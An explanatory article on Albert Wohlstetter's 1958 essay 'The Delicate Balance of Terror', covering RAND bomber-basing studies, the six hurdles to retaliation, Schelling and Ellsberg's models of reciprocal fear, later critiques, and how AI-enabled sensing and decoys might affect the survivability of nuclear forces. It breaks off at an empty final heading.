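# Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror" and its lessons for AI and strategic stability

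## What did Wohlstetter argue about nuclear deterrence?

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) is an essay on nuclear strategy by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Wohlstetter argued that to deter a nuclear attack, a country needs weapons that would survive the attack and could still strike back, and that merely owning nuclear weapons is not enough. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted by Zarate and Sokolski (2009) in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of Wohlstetter's writings, thought it probably the most important article American strategists have produced. Writers on advanced AI now use its reasoning, or ideas it helped to establish, to debate whether AI could expose nuclear forces to a disarming attack and whether rival AI projects could deter each other by threatening sabotage.

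Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, especially one meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Attacking weapons and command systems rather than cities is called counterforce. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. In the 1950s, the United States relied for this on Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that flew the nuclear bombers. Most of these bombers were B-47s, medium-range jets that could not fly from bases in the United States to Soviet targets and back without refuelling.

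Wohlstetter argued against what he called automatic deterrence, the belief that peace is assured once both sides have nuclear weapons. Believers' favourite image was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter attributed this belief to many people, including Winston Churchill and the physicist P. M. S. Blackett in Britain, Raymond Aron and General Pierre Gallois in France, and George Kennan, Dean Acheson and Henry Kissinger in the United States. Kennan had called American worry about surprise attack obsessive. Blackett had concluded that the West should work out how little it could spend on strategic air power and still keep global war abolished. Wohlstetter's list is polemical and groups together people who disagreed about much else, but the belief was common and mattered for budgets.

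### From air bases to deterrence

Wohlstetter came to nuclear deterrence indirectly. In 1951 Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, passed him a question from the Air Force about how SAC should base its bombers overseas. According to Zarate and Sokolski, he at first thought it was an ordinary logistics problem. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) published the full results as RAND report R-266, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*.

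Wohlstetter's team started from a plan under which SAC would keep roughly 1,600 B-47s, including the reconnaissance version, on 30 bases in the United States. Once war began, SAC would send nearly all the combat-ready ones to about 70 bases abroad. The team asked what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked the bombers themselves. They estimated that in 1956 a single mass strike using 120 atomic bombs against SAC could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers. If SAC had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the estimated loss fell below 20 per cent. The bombers were more vulnerable overseas, where warning times were too short for evacuation and a small number of bombs would destroy most of those that had survived at home.

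Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended that the bombers operate from the United States and land abroad only to refuel, for two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory. Refuelling entirely from tanker aircraft would have eliminated the need for foreign bases, but it would have made a campaign more than three times as expensive. The Air Force had accepted the main conclusion by late 1953, before the full report was out.

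Wohlstetter found that some ways of protecting SAC's bombers were easier for the Soviets to offset than others, and this finding carried over into everything he wrote later. Soviet planners could respond to more bases with proportionally more bombs, and to aircraft spread around each base with bigger bombs. Evacuating the aircraft before the bombs fell remained effective over a wide range of Soviet strength.

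A second study addressed deterrence directly and added the threat of missiles. In RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), Wohlstetter and his team called matching the Russians plane for plane irrelevant to deterrence, since one atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy many modern jets on the ground. Both studies were secret, but the essay gave the public their reasoning, with figures from the public record. Wohlstetter dated the RAND version of the essay, P-1472, 6 November 1958 and revised it in December. *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version in January, Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959).

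### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter argued that counting weapons before a war measures the power to strike first, while the power to strike second depends on what is left after six successive obstacles. He assessed existing and planned American weapons against each obstacle.

The first obstacle is keeping a force operating for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms that make it politically intolerable. Missiles moved about in truck caravans might be hard to hit, but they would have to use European roads, and Wohlstetter expected serious trouble from allied governments as a result.

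Next, the force must survive the attack. Wohlstetter thought that keeping bombers on ground alert deep inside a radar network was a good defense against attacking bombers, much less good against intercontinental missiles, and "not good at all" against missiles fired from the sea. According to Senate hearings in 1956, Strategic Air Command's bombers flew an average of 31 hours in a 732-hour month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air at any moment, which would have greatly helped the force survive.

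Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order to the surviving forces. This was a problem for Polaris, the submarine-launched missile then in development. A hidden submarine is very hard to destroy, but an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres that send the order.

The fourth hurdle is reaching enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission. Most of the bomber force could not do this without tankers or bases close to the Soviet Union, and Wohlstetter expected that to remain true until the mid-1960s. The fifth is getting past fighters and defensive missiles. Polaris was again at a disadvantage here, as was Minuteman, a planned solid-fuelled missile. Their designers made them small so they would be easy to move or disperse, which left little room for decoys and jammers.

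The last obstacle is destroying the target itself. Five half-megaton weapons (each equal to 500,000 tons of TNT), landing on average two miles off, might kill half the population of a city of 900,000 if the inhabitants had no shelters. If they had shelters that could resist 100 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, the attacker would need about 60 such weapons, and deep rock shelters might raise the number above a thousand. Small, inaccurate missiles were therefore poorly suited to attacking a sheltered population.

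"A system must get over all six," he wrote. He attached no probabilities to the hurdles, but the arithmetic is easy to supply. Suppose a weapon has a 0.8 chance at each hurdle and the chances are independent. Its chance of clearing all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

so a force that looks sound at every stage delivers about a quarter of its weapons. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. A weapon with a 0.95 chance at five hurdles and 0.05 at the sixth gets through about 4 per cent of the time. Perfecting one of its strong points barely changes that figure, while doubling the weak one doubles it. This is why Wohlstetter had so little patience with announcements that some new missile had solved the problem. It is also why he expected a sensible enemy to put its effort into whichever hurdle the defender cleared worst.

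Treating the hurdles to retaliation as independent is a simplification, and the essay gives reasons to think it overstates the chance of clearing them all. Money spent on clearing one hurdle leaves fewer weapons to face the next. The small size that helped Polaris and Minuteman survive an attack made it harder for them to penetrate active defenses, the fifth hurdle, and to destroy targets protected by civil defense, the sixth.

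### Ten bombers, and the price of a squadron

Wohlstetter criticized an example from the journalist Richard Rovere for assuming that all ten American bombs in it would reach their targets. Rovere had imagined the Russians with 10,000 warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought that even then, only a madman would be tempted to attack. Wohlstetter replied by supposing that the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive at the edge of a bomb crater. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he gave a bomber about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

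He did not show his calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Ten thousand missiles against ten bombers is 1,000 missiles per bomber. If every missile has the same independent chance *p* of destroying its target, the bomber survives with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to one in a million gives *p* ≈ 0.014, so each missile could fail almost 99 times in 100 and the bomber would still almost certainly be destroyed. If better missiles raised *p* to 0.5, 20 per bomber, or 200 in total, would give the same odds.

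The calculation assumes that each missile's chance of missing is independent of the others'. A thousand missiles with the same guidance fault, or the same wrong map position for the target, would all miss, and firing more would not help. One in a million is therefore too exact a figure for an attack nobody had ever tried. But Rovere's argument depends on the ten bombs being almost certain to arrive, and a small chance that a common fault would spare the bombers does not provide that certainty.

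Rovere's numbers also did not describe any real balance, since SAC had well over a thousand bombers. The cost comparison is closer to the choices the Air Force faced. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment for getting through defences, cost perhaps $500 million over five years. One Soviet intercontinental missile, costing perhaps $16 million, might destroy an unprotected squadron on the ground, a cost ratio of about 31 to 1. Wohlstetter lowered this to "some ten for one or better" to allow for failures and misses, which amounts to about three missiles per squadron. On those terms the Soviet Union could cancel every extra dollar spent on unprotected bombers for about ten cents, so the United States could not buy safety just by adding more of them.

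The ten-to-one cost ratio between a squadron and three missiles holds only if the squadron is parked together in the open. Wohlstetter's point was that shelter, warning and some dispersal all change it. The prices are also doubtful. He noted that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. But even if the Soviet missile had cost five times what he assumed, three of them would still have cost only half as much as a squadron.

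Wohlstetter's main example was the American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Washington had decided to station intermediate-range Thor and Jupiter missiles in allied countries. From so close, the Soviet Union could hit them with 50 to 100 times the explosive yield it could deliver across the ocean, with more than twice the accuracy and almost no warning. The missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep loaded for long. According to press reports, they would have no blast-resistant shelters, and under joint control two governments would have to agree before anyone fired them. Wohlstetter argued that, whoever owned the missiles, "they would not be able to deter any attack which they could not survive." He applied the same argument to allies such as France that hoped to deter Moscow with small forces of their own.

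### An enemy who cooperates

Wohlstetter argued that many capable people were confident despite this unfavourable arithmetic partly because they assumed the Soviet Union would attack in ways that suited the defender. They expected Soviet bombers to come in a mass over the Arctic, straight through the American radar line, after refuelling over Canada. Some even assumed that ground troops would first spend days visibly preparing. Wohlstetter called these plans "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", and a Russian planning a war would rank them near the bottom.

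The phrase came from something Wohlstetter had seen in official practice. The 1956 study criticized war games, including some at the highest levels, for fixing the amount of warning by assumption. The players on the Soviet side could not fly under or around the radar. In these games the Russians devastated the United States and SAC devastated Russia in return, which officials took as proof that the deterrent worked. RAND's own analysis let the attacker look for gaps, assumed it had forces no larger than the intelligence estimates, and found that well-planned surprise attacks could prevent a retaliatory strike of any size.

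He found the same habit in arguments about smaller wars. People who wanted battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the West's shortage of troops tended to imagine a Soviet attacker who did not use them. Soviet exercises, as the military newspaper *Red Star* described them, generally gave atomic weapons only to the attacking side, so Soviet officers apparently also planned for the Western strategies they preferred. The phrase about preferred strategies does not appear in the shorter *Foreign Affairs* version, though the criticism of imaginary, cooperative Soviet leaders does.

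Wohlstetter also rejected the argument, made by some military writers, that no government would dare to start a nuclear war because nobody could predict how it would go. He thought they had mistaken the defender's uncertainty for the attacker's, and wrote that "it is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his." The defender may not know how many missiles the attacker has or how accurate they are, but the attacker has a much better idea. The attacker can also watch how the defender performs at each of the six hurdles, over months or years, and choose the most favorable day to strike. A closed society has a further advantage over an open one because it hides its forces better.

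He illustrated this with a remark by Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who told the press on 3 December 1941 that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan". Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four days later. The 1956 study had a better example, an American staff conference on 26 November that judged an early Japanese attack improbable because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether their chances at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most leaned towards the worse odds, but they went ahead with the attack.

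An attacker's own uncertainty may still help deter an attack. RAND asked how much of a gamble the attack would be and what alternatives the attacker had. A Soviet planner in 1960 would have had real doubts about a first salvo of untried missiles, and Wohlstetter accepted that such a planner would take precautions against them. But he denied that the defender could treat its own ignorance as a deterrent.

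### Hard, but feasible

Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a comparison between the risks of striking and the risks of waiting. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he could imagine its leaders expecting to lose fewer than that by striking first. They might see striking as the smaller risk if, for example, they faced a disastrous defeat in a war on the periphery or a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, or feared that the Americans were about to attack. Blackett, whom Wohlstetter had criticized, answered in 1962 that Wohlstetter could never have imagined himself giving such an order. They disagreed about what frightened leaders would do, which calculations about missiles can't settle.

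Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible", and that at critical points the United States *might* lack the power to deter, depending on choices it had yet to make. The 1956 study stated more bluntly that there would be no adequate objective basis for deterrence unless American plans changed drastically. Even so, Zarate and Sokolski record, Wohlstetter and his colleagues added that they did not think a Russian attack was imminent, because a force's vulnerability shows only what an enemy could do, not what it intends. His argument did not rest on missile numbers, and he rejected the claim of a "missile gap" in Soviet favour that became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

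Wohlstetter seems to have worried that readers would see only the pessimism in his argument. In a paragraph that appears in the *Foreign Affairs* text but not the RAND paper, he said that he wanted to avoid creating "the extreme opposite impression". He argued there that bombers and missiles are much easier to protect than cities because they can move, disperse, take shelter and respond quickly to warning, and because only some of them have to survive. He again called deterrence "vital and feasible" in a reply to an Air Force general in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960). He also rejected "minimum deterrence", the view that a country needs some surviving weapons but can secure them with little effort.

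RAND's secret work had already proposed about fifty measures to protect SAC, including wider radar coverage, faster evacuation, shelters, spare airfields and sturdier communications. The programme would have cost about 5 per cent of what the United States planned to spend on SAC and its defence, and less than $60 million of that had to be committed immediately. On this analysis, leaving out these measures would waste the other 95 per cent on bombers that would be destroyed on the ground.

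## How did the argument shape the idea of strategic stability, and was it right?

If each of two countries can disarm the other by attacking first, neither can safely wait. Wohlstetter compared this situation to the gun duel in an old Western, where holding back would be extraordinarily risky because each side could reasonably hope to survive only by shooting first. If both sides' weapons could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, neither would need to attack first.

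Others had used a similar image before Wohlstetter. In September 1944 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists compared nuclear powers to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square. In a 1968 letter that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter noted that the committee's report also predicted that a country whose cities had been bombed would devastate the attacker's cities the next day. The two ideas conflict, because shooting first gains nothing if retaliation is certain. The economist Jacob Viner had seen the problem in November 1945. He expected bombs to be too scarce to use on anything but cities, so he thought it hardly mattered whose cities burned at nine in the morning and whose at noon. But once bombs were plentiful enough to use against bombers on the ground, the order of attack mattered a great deal.

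### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how such a duel could start even if neither side wanted to fight. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and each layer of suspicion adds a reason to fire. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still become its victims. Sethi (2012), in *Reciprocal fear and castle doctrine*, quotes the burglar passage in a discussion of self-defence laws.

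Schelling wrote that paper in the spring of 1958, some months before Wohlstetter's essay, so the essay did not prompt it. But according to Wohlstetter's letter, Schelling had read at least some of RAND's secret work on the vulnerability of bombers. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a study of Schelling's ideas, records that he later acknowledged the essay had profoundly influenced him.

A simplified model illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that peace costs a leader nothing, that striking first costs *a* (the damage from whatever retaliation survives), and that being struck first costs *b*. If the leader waits, there is a chance *p* that the enemy attacks, so waiting costs *p* × *b* on average. Striking first looks better when

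*p* × *b* > *a*, or *p* > *a*/*b*.

Suppose *b* is 100. If the rival's weapons are exposed, *a* might be only 20, which makes the threshold 0.2. A leader who saw a one-in-four chance of being attacked would do better to strike. If the rival protects its weapons well enough to raise *a* to 90, the threshold rises to 0.9, and striking makes sense only if the leader thinks the chance of an attack is above 90%.

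Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave a fuller version, partly to formalise what Wohlstetter had argued. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk". His version allows peace itself to go badly. If doing nothing costs *c* even when no attack comes, the threshold becomes

(*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

With *a* at 20 and *b* at 100, a *c* of 10 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.11. A *c* above 20 makes striking look better even to a leader who has no fear of being attacked. Wohlstetter had this case in mind when he wrote about a Soviet government facing a disastrous defeat abroad or a spreading revolt. If *a* is 90 and *b* is still 100, a *c* of 20 lowers the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.875.

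The model also shows when each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. Suppose both sides have a threshold of 0.2, and a false alarm raises one side's estimate of *p* to 0.25. That side now has a reason to strike. Its rival can work this out, and so has a reason to raise its own estimate. If both thresholds are 0.9, the same alarm gives neither side a reason to strike. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both thresholds were low. He did not expect anyone to fill in exact numbers, and described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

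Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen can start a war only if someone decides that waiting to identify it is too dangerous. So an attack must look worse than the risk of being attacked, as well as worse than peace, even to a frightened leader with bad information. If striking an hour later would be no worse than striking now, that leader can use the hour to find out what happened.

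### Missiles that provoke, bombers that turn back

Wohlstetter objected to the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe because they were vulnerable and also because they could take part in an American first strike. From close range they would be good at destroying Soviet weapons on the ground, so Soviet leaders might reasonably conclude that the United States had put them there to strike first. Wohlstetter thought a force of this kind "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

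Ellsberg used the same missiles as his worked example. They would add little to *a*, Soviet losses from striking first, because a well-planned strike would destroy them, but they would add a lot to *b*, Soviet losses from being struck first. If *b* rises from 100 to 125 while *a* stays at 20, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.16. *p* may also rise, because the missiles make an American first strike more rewarding, and a planner who counted only the extra warheads would miss both effects.

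Keeping bombers on alert, spreading weapons over many sites and moving them about all help protect a force from surprise attack, but they also make accidents more likely, because more people have to handle more weapons in less time. Wohlstetter called this "a very unpleasant interaction" and pointed to two accidents involving B-47 bombers in 1958, at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina. He did not think either was likely to have started a war, and he worried more about a government misreading an ambiguous signal.

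The Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure reduced one of these dangers. After a serious but uncertain warning, bombers would take off and fly towards their targets, then turn back unless they received a definite order to go on. If their orders had instead been to continue unless recalled, a single bomber whose radio broke during a false alarm could have started a war by itself.

Wohlstetter warned that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated alarms, the chance of this would approach certainty. He gave no figures, but suppose that 500 bombers take off at each alarm and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of missing the recall. The chance that at least one flies on is

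1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

for one alarm, and about 0.63 over 20 alarms. Under the fail-safe rule, the same radio failures during a real attack would cost the United States only a small fraction of its retaliation. The procedure therefore made accidents less likely without leaving the bombers on the ground to be destroyed.

Nobody could reliably recall missiles after launch, so a government would need much clearer evidence of an attack before firing them than before launching forces it could call back. The missiles therefore had to be able to survive while it waited. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) wanted far more money for command centres and communications that would survive an attack. They also suggested locks on the weapons that would open only with a code from a responsible command.

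Wohlstetter was sceptical of President Eisenhower's popular "open skies" proposal, under which each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air. He accepted that photographs could help check a list of bases or reveal an attack that needed long, visible preparation. But a missile force that is always ready looks the same on the day of an attack as on any other day, and a training flight may look like the start of a raid. He wrote that no camera could "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet". Inspection might support an agreement, but it could not replace weapons able to survive a surprise attack.

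### From an argument to a doctrine

These ideas contributed to what strategists came to call strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms-race stability). This aim can conflict with disarmament. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that concern about surprise attack can be a reason for a treaty to allow more missiles rather than fewer.

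Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker can cut them to 100 by firing 200, one at each. If it has 400, the attacker must fire two at each, or 800 in all. If it has 800, the attacker must fire three at each, or 2,400. So a treaty that limits each side to 200 missiles permits a disarming strike, while a limit of 400 does not. Wohlstetter also argued that the smaller and more exposed the permitted forces are, the fewer hidden weapons a cheat needs. If a treaty abolished the weapons, he thought, even a few hidden ones would give an overwhelming advantage.

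Schelling also gave soldiers a new way to think about arms control. His 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, reprinted in *Daedalus* (Schelling, 2005), presented measures against surprise attack as part of a national military policy. Two enemies could cooperate on them because each was safer if the other felt safe enough not to strike first.

Schelling's influence on policy is easier to trace than Wohlstetter's. Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the case in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reached many members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. The same study says that strategic stability was arguably the intellectual basis for the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, which limited missile defences and long-range weapons. The reasoning was that neither side would want to start a war if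 the other could always retaliate, and that missile defences could undermine this.

Wohlstetter did not share that view of defences. In his 1968 letter, he thought defending missile silos with anti-missile weapons was a very likely way to keep deterrence stable in the 1970s. The 1972 treaty, which tightly restricted such weapons, reflected his concern with retaliation but also rested on a belief in mutual vulnerability that he did not hold.

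Zarate and Sokolski's volume credits Wohlstetter and his colleagues with introducing fail-safe operations and the basing of missiles in hardened underground silos. Wohlstetter wrote that he and Fred Hoffman had proposed, in February 1954, the system of hardening that the United States adopted in the 1960s. These claims come from Wohlstetter and his admirers. They show that he made the proposals early, but the Air Force might have hardened its missile bases without him.

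Some readers took a much simpler lesson from the essay. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted Wohlstetter's article in February 1959 with a preface by its editor, John F. Loosbrock. Loosbrock understood the essay's central point, but he concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal", and used the article to argue against people who wanted to spend less on bombers and missiles. He rejected Wohlstetter's call for stronger conventional forces because, under the existing budget, the money would have to come from nuclear forces.

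Loosbrock's conclusion does not follow from the essay, which had shown how cheaply an enemy could cancel out extra bombers parked in the open. But Wohlstetter did give the Air Force some encouragement. He and Henry Rowen argued in 1959 that the strategic budget should grow, and that the United States should be able to attack Soviet weapons as well as cities, with much better intelligence on where those weapons were. They wanted this ability to limit the damage if deterrence failed. But Soviet planners would have seen a force that could find and destroy their weapons, and could not have known that it would only strike second. In the model, such a force raises both *b* and *p*. Schelling recognised in 1960 that much of what makes attacking more dangerous for an enemy also makes waiting more dangerous.

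In a memorandum during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised Kennedy to plan any use of nuclear weapons as a way of raising the risk for both sides and so forcing the Soviet Union to back down. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds this advice hard to reconcile with the pursuit of stability, and argues that American policy contained the same contradiction for decades. It also notes that strategists have never agreed on a definition of strategic stability.

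### Did the missile gap matter?

In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Officials had already conceded, in a document in the State Department collection, that the previous estimate of 50 to 100 was probably too high. Soviet leaders had apparently chosen to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one. The agencies judged that this force gravely threatened a number of American cities but was only a "limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50 and calling the threat serious.

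This finding ended the case for a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. It weakened Wohlstetter's argument much less, as he had criticised the idea in about 1960 in comments on Kennedy's speeches. He objected to comparing only the forces each side had before an attack. He also disliked the word "gap" because it suggested that the danger would pass once the United States caught up, since a gap "would seem by definition to have something solid on the other side". He thought the trouble had begun before long-range missiles existed, when the Air Force added bombers without protecting them.

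His studies support him on this, because they found that the American force was vulnerable even to an attack without intercontinental missiles. The RAND team's work on air bases had found that as few as 30 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could have deadly results, at a time when intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 bombs. Its 1956 report found that Soviet bombers alone could destroy the force the United States planned to have in 1961.

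The estimate does count against Wohlstetter's forecast that the Soviets would have a significant ability to attack with essentially no warning in the early 1960s, though. At his rate of about three missiles for each group of parked bombers, 25 launchers could have hit about eight bases in a first salvo. Strategic Air Command already had 28 or 29 bases in the continental United States in 1956. Most of the Soviet ability to hit the United States still lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and warning worked best against bombers.

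He was more accurate about Europe. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets. Any Thor or Jupiter without a shelter was as exposed as he had said. The estimate also described the Soviet launch sites as "soft", meaning they had little protection against blast. Soviet leaders therefore had more reason than American leaders in 1961 to worry about losing their missiles to a first strike.

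### Would a small chance of retaliation be enough?

Critics, including Blackett, have more often objected that Wohlstetter set the requirements for deterrence too high. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in 1969 that any real political leader would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that an attacker would be deterred if it merely doubted that it could destroy all of its opponent's weapons. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued that once both sides could retaliate, further advantages in weapons meant little. In these critics' view, Wohlstetter treated war as a calculation about percentages, when no sane government would accept even a small chance of losing a city.

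The objection is convincing for a government that can choose peace. Wohlstetter and Rowen answered it by considering a government that doubts it has that choice. They imagined Soviet leaders who expected to lose ten million people to retaliation if they struck first, but perhaps 150 million if the United States did. In the model, those figures give a threshold of 10/150, or about 0.07, so leaders who saw a one-in-ten chance of an American attack would lose fewer people on average by striking first. If retaliation would kill 100 million, the threshold rises to 0.67. This is why Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted the expected losses from retaliation to be many times ten million, even though ten million deaths would deter almost anyone in ordinary times.

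Critics can reply that no leader could count on losing only ten million. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the first strike goes wrong and retaliation kills 100 million. The expected loss is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 million,

and the threshold rises to about 0.19. Doubt about the attack therefore helps to deter it, as Waltz argued, but it leaves the threshold far below the one that a well-protected force would provide.

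Schelling's work helps to show where each side is right. In the same book, he argued that a threat can work even if it carries only a small risk of general war, say one chance in twenty. A government thinking of starting a crisis may decide that the prize isn't worth that risk. The threat works because the government can avoid the risk by doing nothing. But in the case that worried Wohlstetter, doing nothing also seems dangerous, so the government may prefer a small chance of retaliation.

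History gives the critics some support. By Wohlstetter's account, neither side had a second-strike capability in the 1950s, and the Soviet bombers were even more concentrated and vulnerable than the American ones. That was close to his gun duel, yet neither side fired. But the peace is weak evidence that the risk was small. Schelling compared a crisis that passes safely to a single turn at Russian roulette, since surviving one turn does not show that the game is safe. American leaders may also have stayed calm because they did not know how exposed their bombers were, since the findings shocked even RAND's managers in 1953. Bundy was confident that a few surviving bombs would deter, but by the time he wrote, both countries had missiles in silos and submarines, and much of the protection Wohlstetter had asked for was in place.

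## Could advanced AI expose nuclear forces to a first strike?

Much of the protection the United States and the Soviet Union had built for their nuclear forces by 1969 depended on hiding them. Missile submarines survive because an enemy cannot find them, and so do the missile trucks that Russia and China now move by road. If AI made these weapons easy to find, planners would have to ask, as Wohlstetter did about bombers parked in the open, how many would survive an attack and whether the order to fire could get through.

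According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a country whose artificial general intelligence (AGI) could disable every rival arsenal could demand tribute or annex territory without fear of reprisal. AGI roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If AGI could not disable those arsenals, the countries that lost the AI race would have less power abroad but could still deter an invasion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had claimed that superintelligence (AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib thought he could be right but wrote that they "remain unsure", partly because the weapons are simple, old technology and physics limits what sensors can detect through churning seawater.

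Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on the second strike, but they do not cite Wohlstetter. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) cites the 1958 essay as a source for the idea of strategic stability. Neither work goes through the six hurdles to retaliation, but the dangers they describe mainly concern three: surviving the attack, getting the order through and penetrating defences. AI has much less effect on a missile's range or the damage a warhead does. It could also affect the hurdle of running a force safely in peacetime, if governments let machines decide when to fire.

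### Submarines and mobile missiles

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, assessed these dangers system by system on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They thought submarines were the hardest target, because searchers must cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines make very little noise. But AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that may pick up a wake on the surface. Underwater drones might then follow whatever the sensors found.

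Those drones are the weak point because most have low endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Horowitz adds that monitoring even the narrow passages British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. The side being tracked can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

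A nuclear power may not always respond in time when its submarines can be tracked. From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet Navy was slow to adapt. The United States could never have destroyed them all at once, but they were partly exposed for years.

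Mobile missiles look more vulnerable. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals probably already give the United States more data than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in such data. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares this with the phone apps that American car insurers offer discounts for using. An insurer can use a phone's location and movements to learn a customer's habits and even tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken expects AI to track missiles, submarines and leaders in a similar way, using hacked phones, drones and sensors in space. But missile crews, unlike drivers who agree to be tracked, have strong reasons to leave their phones behind and vary their routines.

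Even after an attacker finds a launcher, Horowitz points out, it can move before a weapon arrives. If it travels at 60 kilometres an hour and half an hour passes between the last sighting and the strike, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres (π × 30²). Cutting the delay to ten minutes shrinks the area to about 310 square kilometres, a ninth of the size. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so these figures overstate the area an attacker would have to search, but they show why faster analysis would help so much. Driving faster, one of the cheap countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention, works well because doubling the speed quadruples the area. Their other suggestions include netting over roads and dummy launchers, neither of which requires advanced AI.

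### Better decoys

AI could make those dummies much more convincing. Rehman (2025), in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects it to help forces hide as well as search. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar return and heat of real equipment. Rehman imagines underwater drones that adjust their signatures to mimic missile submarines, and software that splices false images into an enemy's satellite feed. He draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who has described AI as a possible "fog-of-war machine". According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks better deception could keep counterforce attacks unreliable and so preserve nuclear deterrence.

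Suppose a country hides 50 launchers among 450 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart must strike all 500. If software correctly rejects nine decoys in ten, only 95 targets remain, which may be manageable. But if the same software mistakes one real launcher in 20 for a decoy, the attack will spare two or three launchers on average. The attacker can strike more of the doubtful targets to reduce that risk, but then needs more warheads.

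Decoys make an attacker uncertain, and Wohlstetter accepted that such uncertainty could help deter an attack. Attackers can also use deception. Rehman's examples include deepfakes of people in a country's nuclear chain of command, which could interfere with an order to retaliate. He expects constant uncertainty to discourage some first strikes but encourage arms races and more aggressive spying.

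### Interceptors and orders

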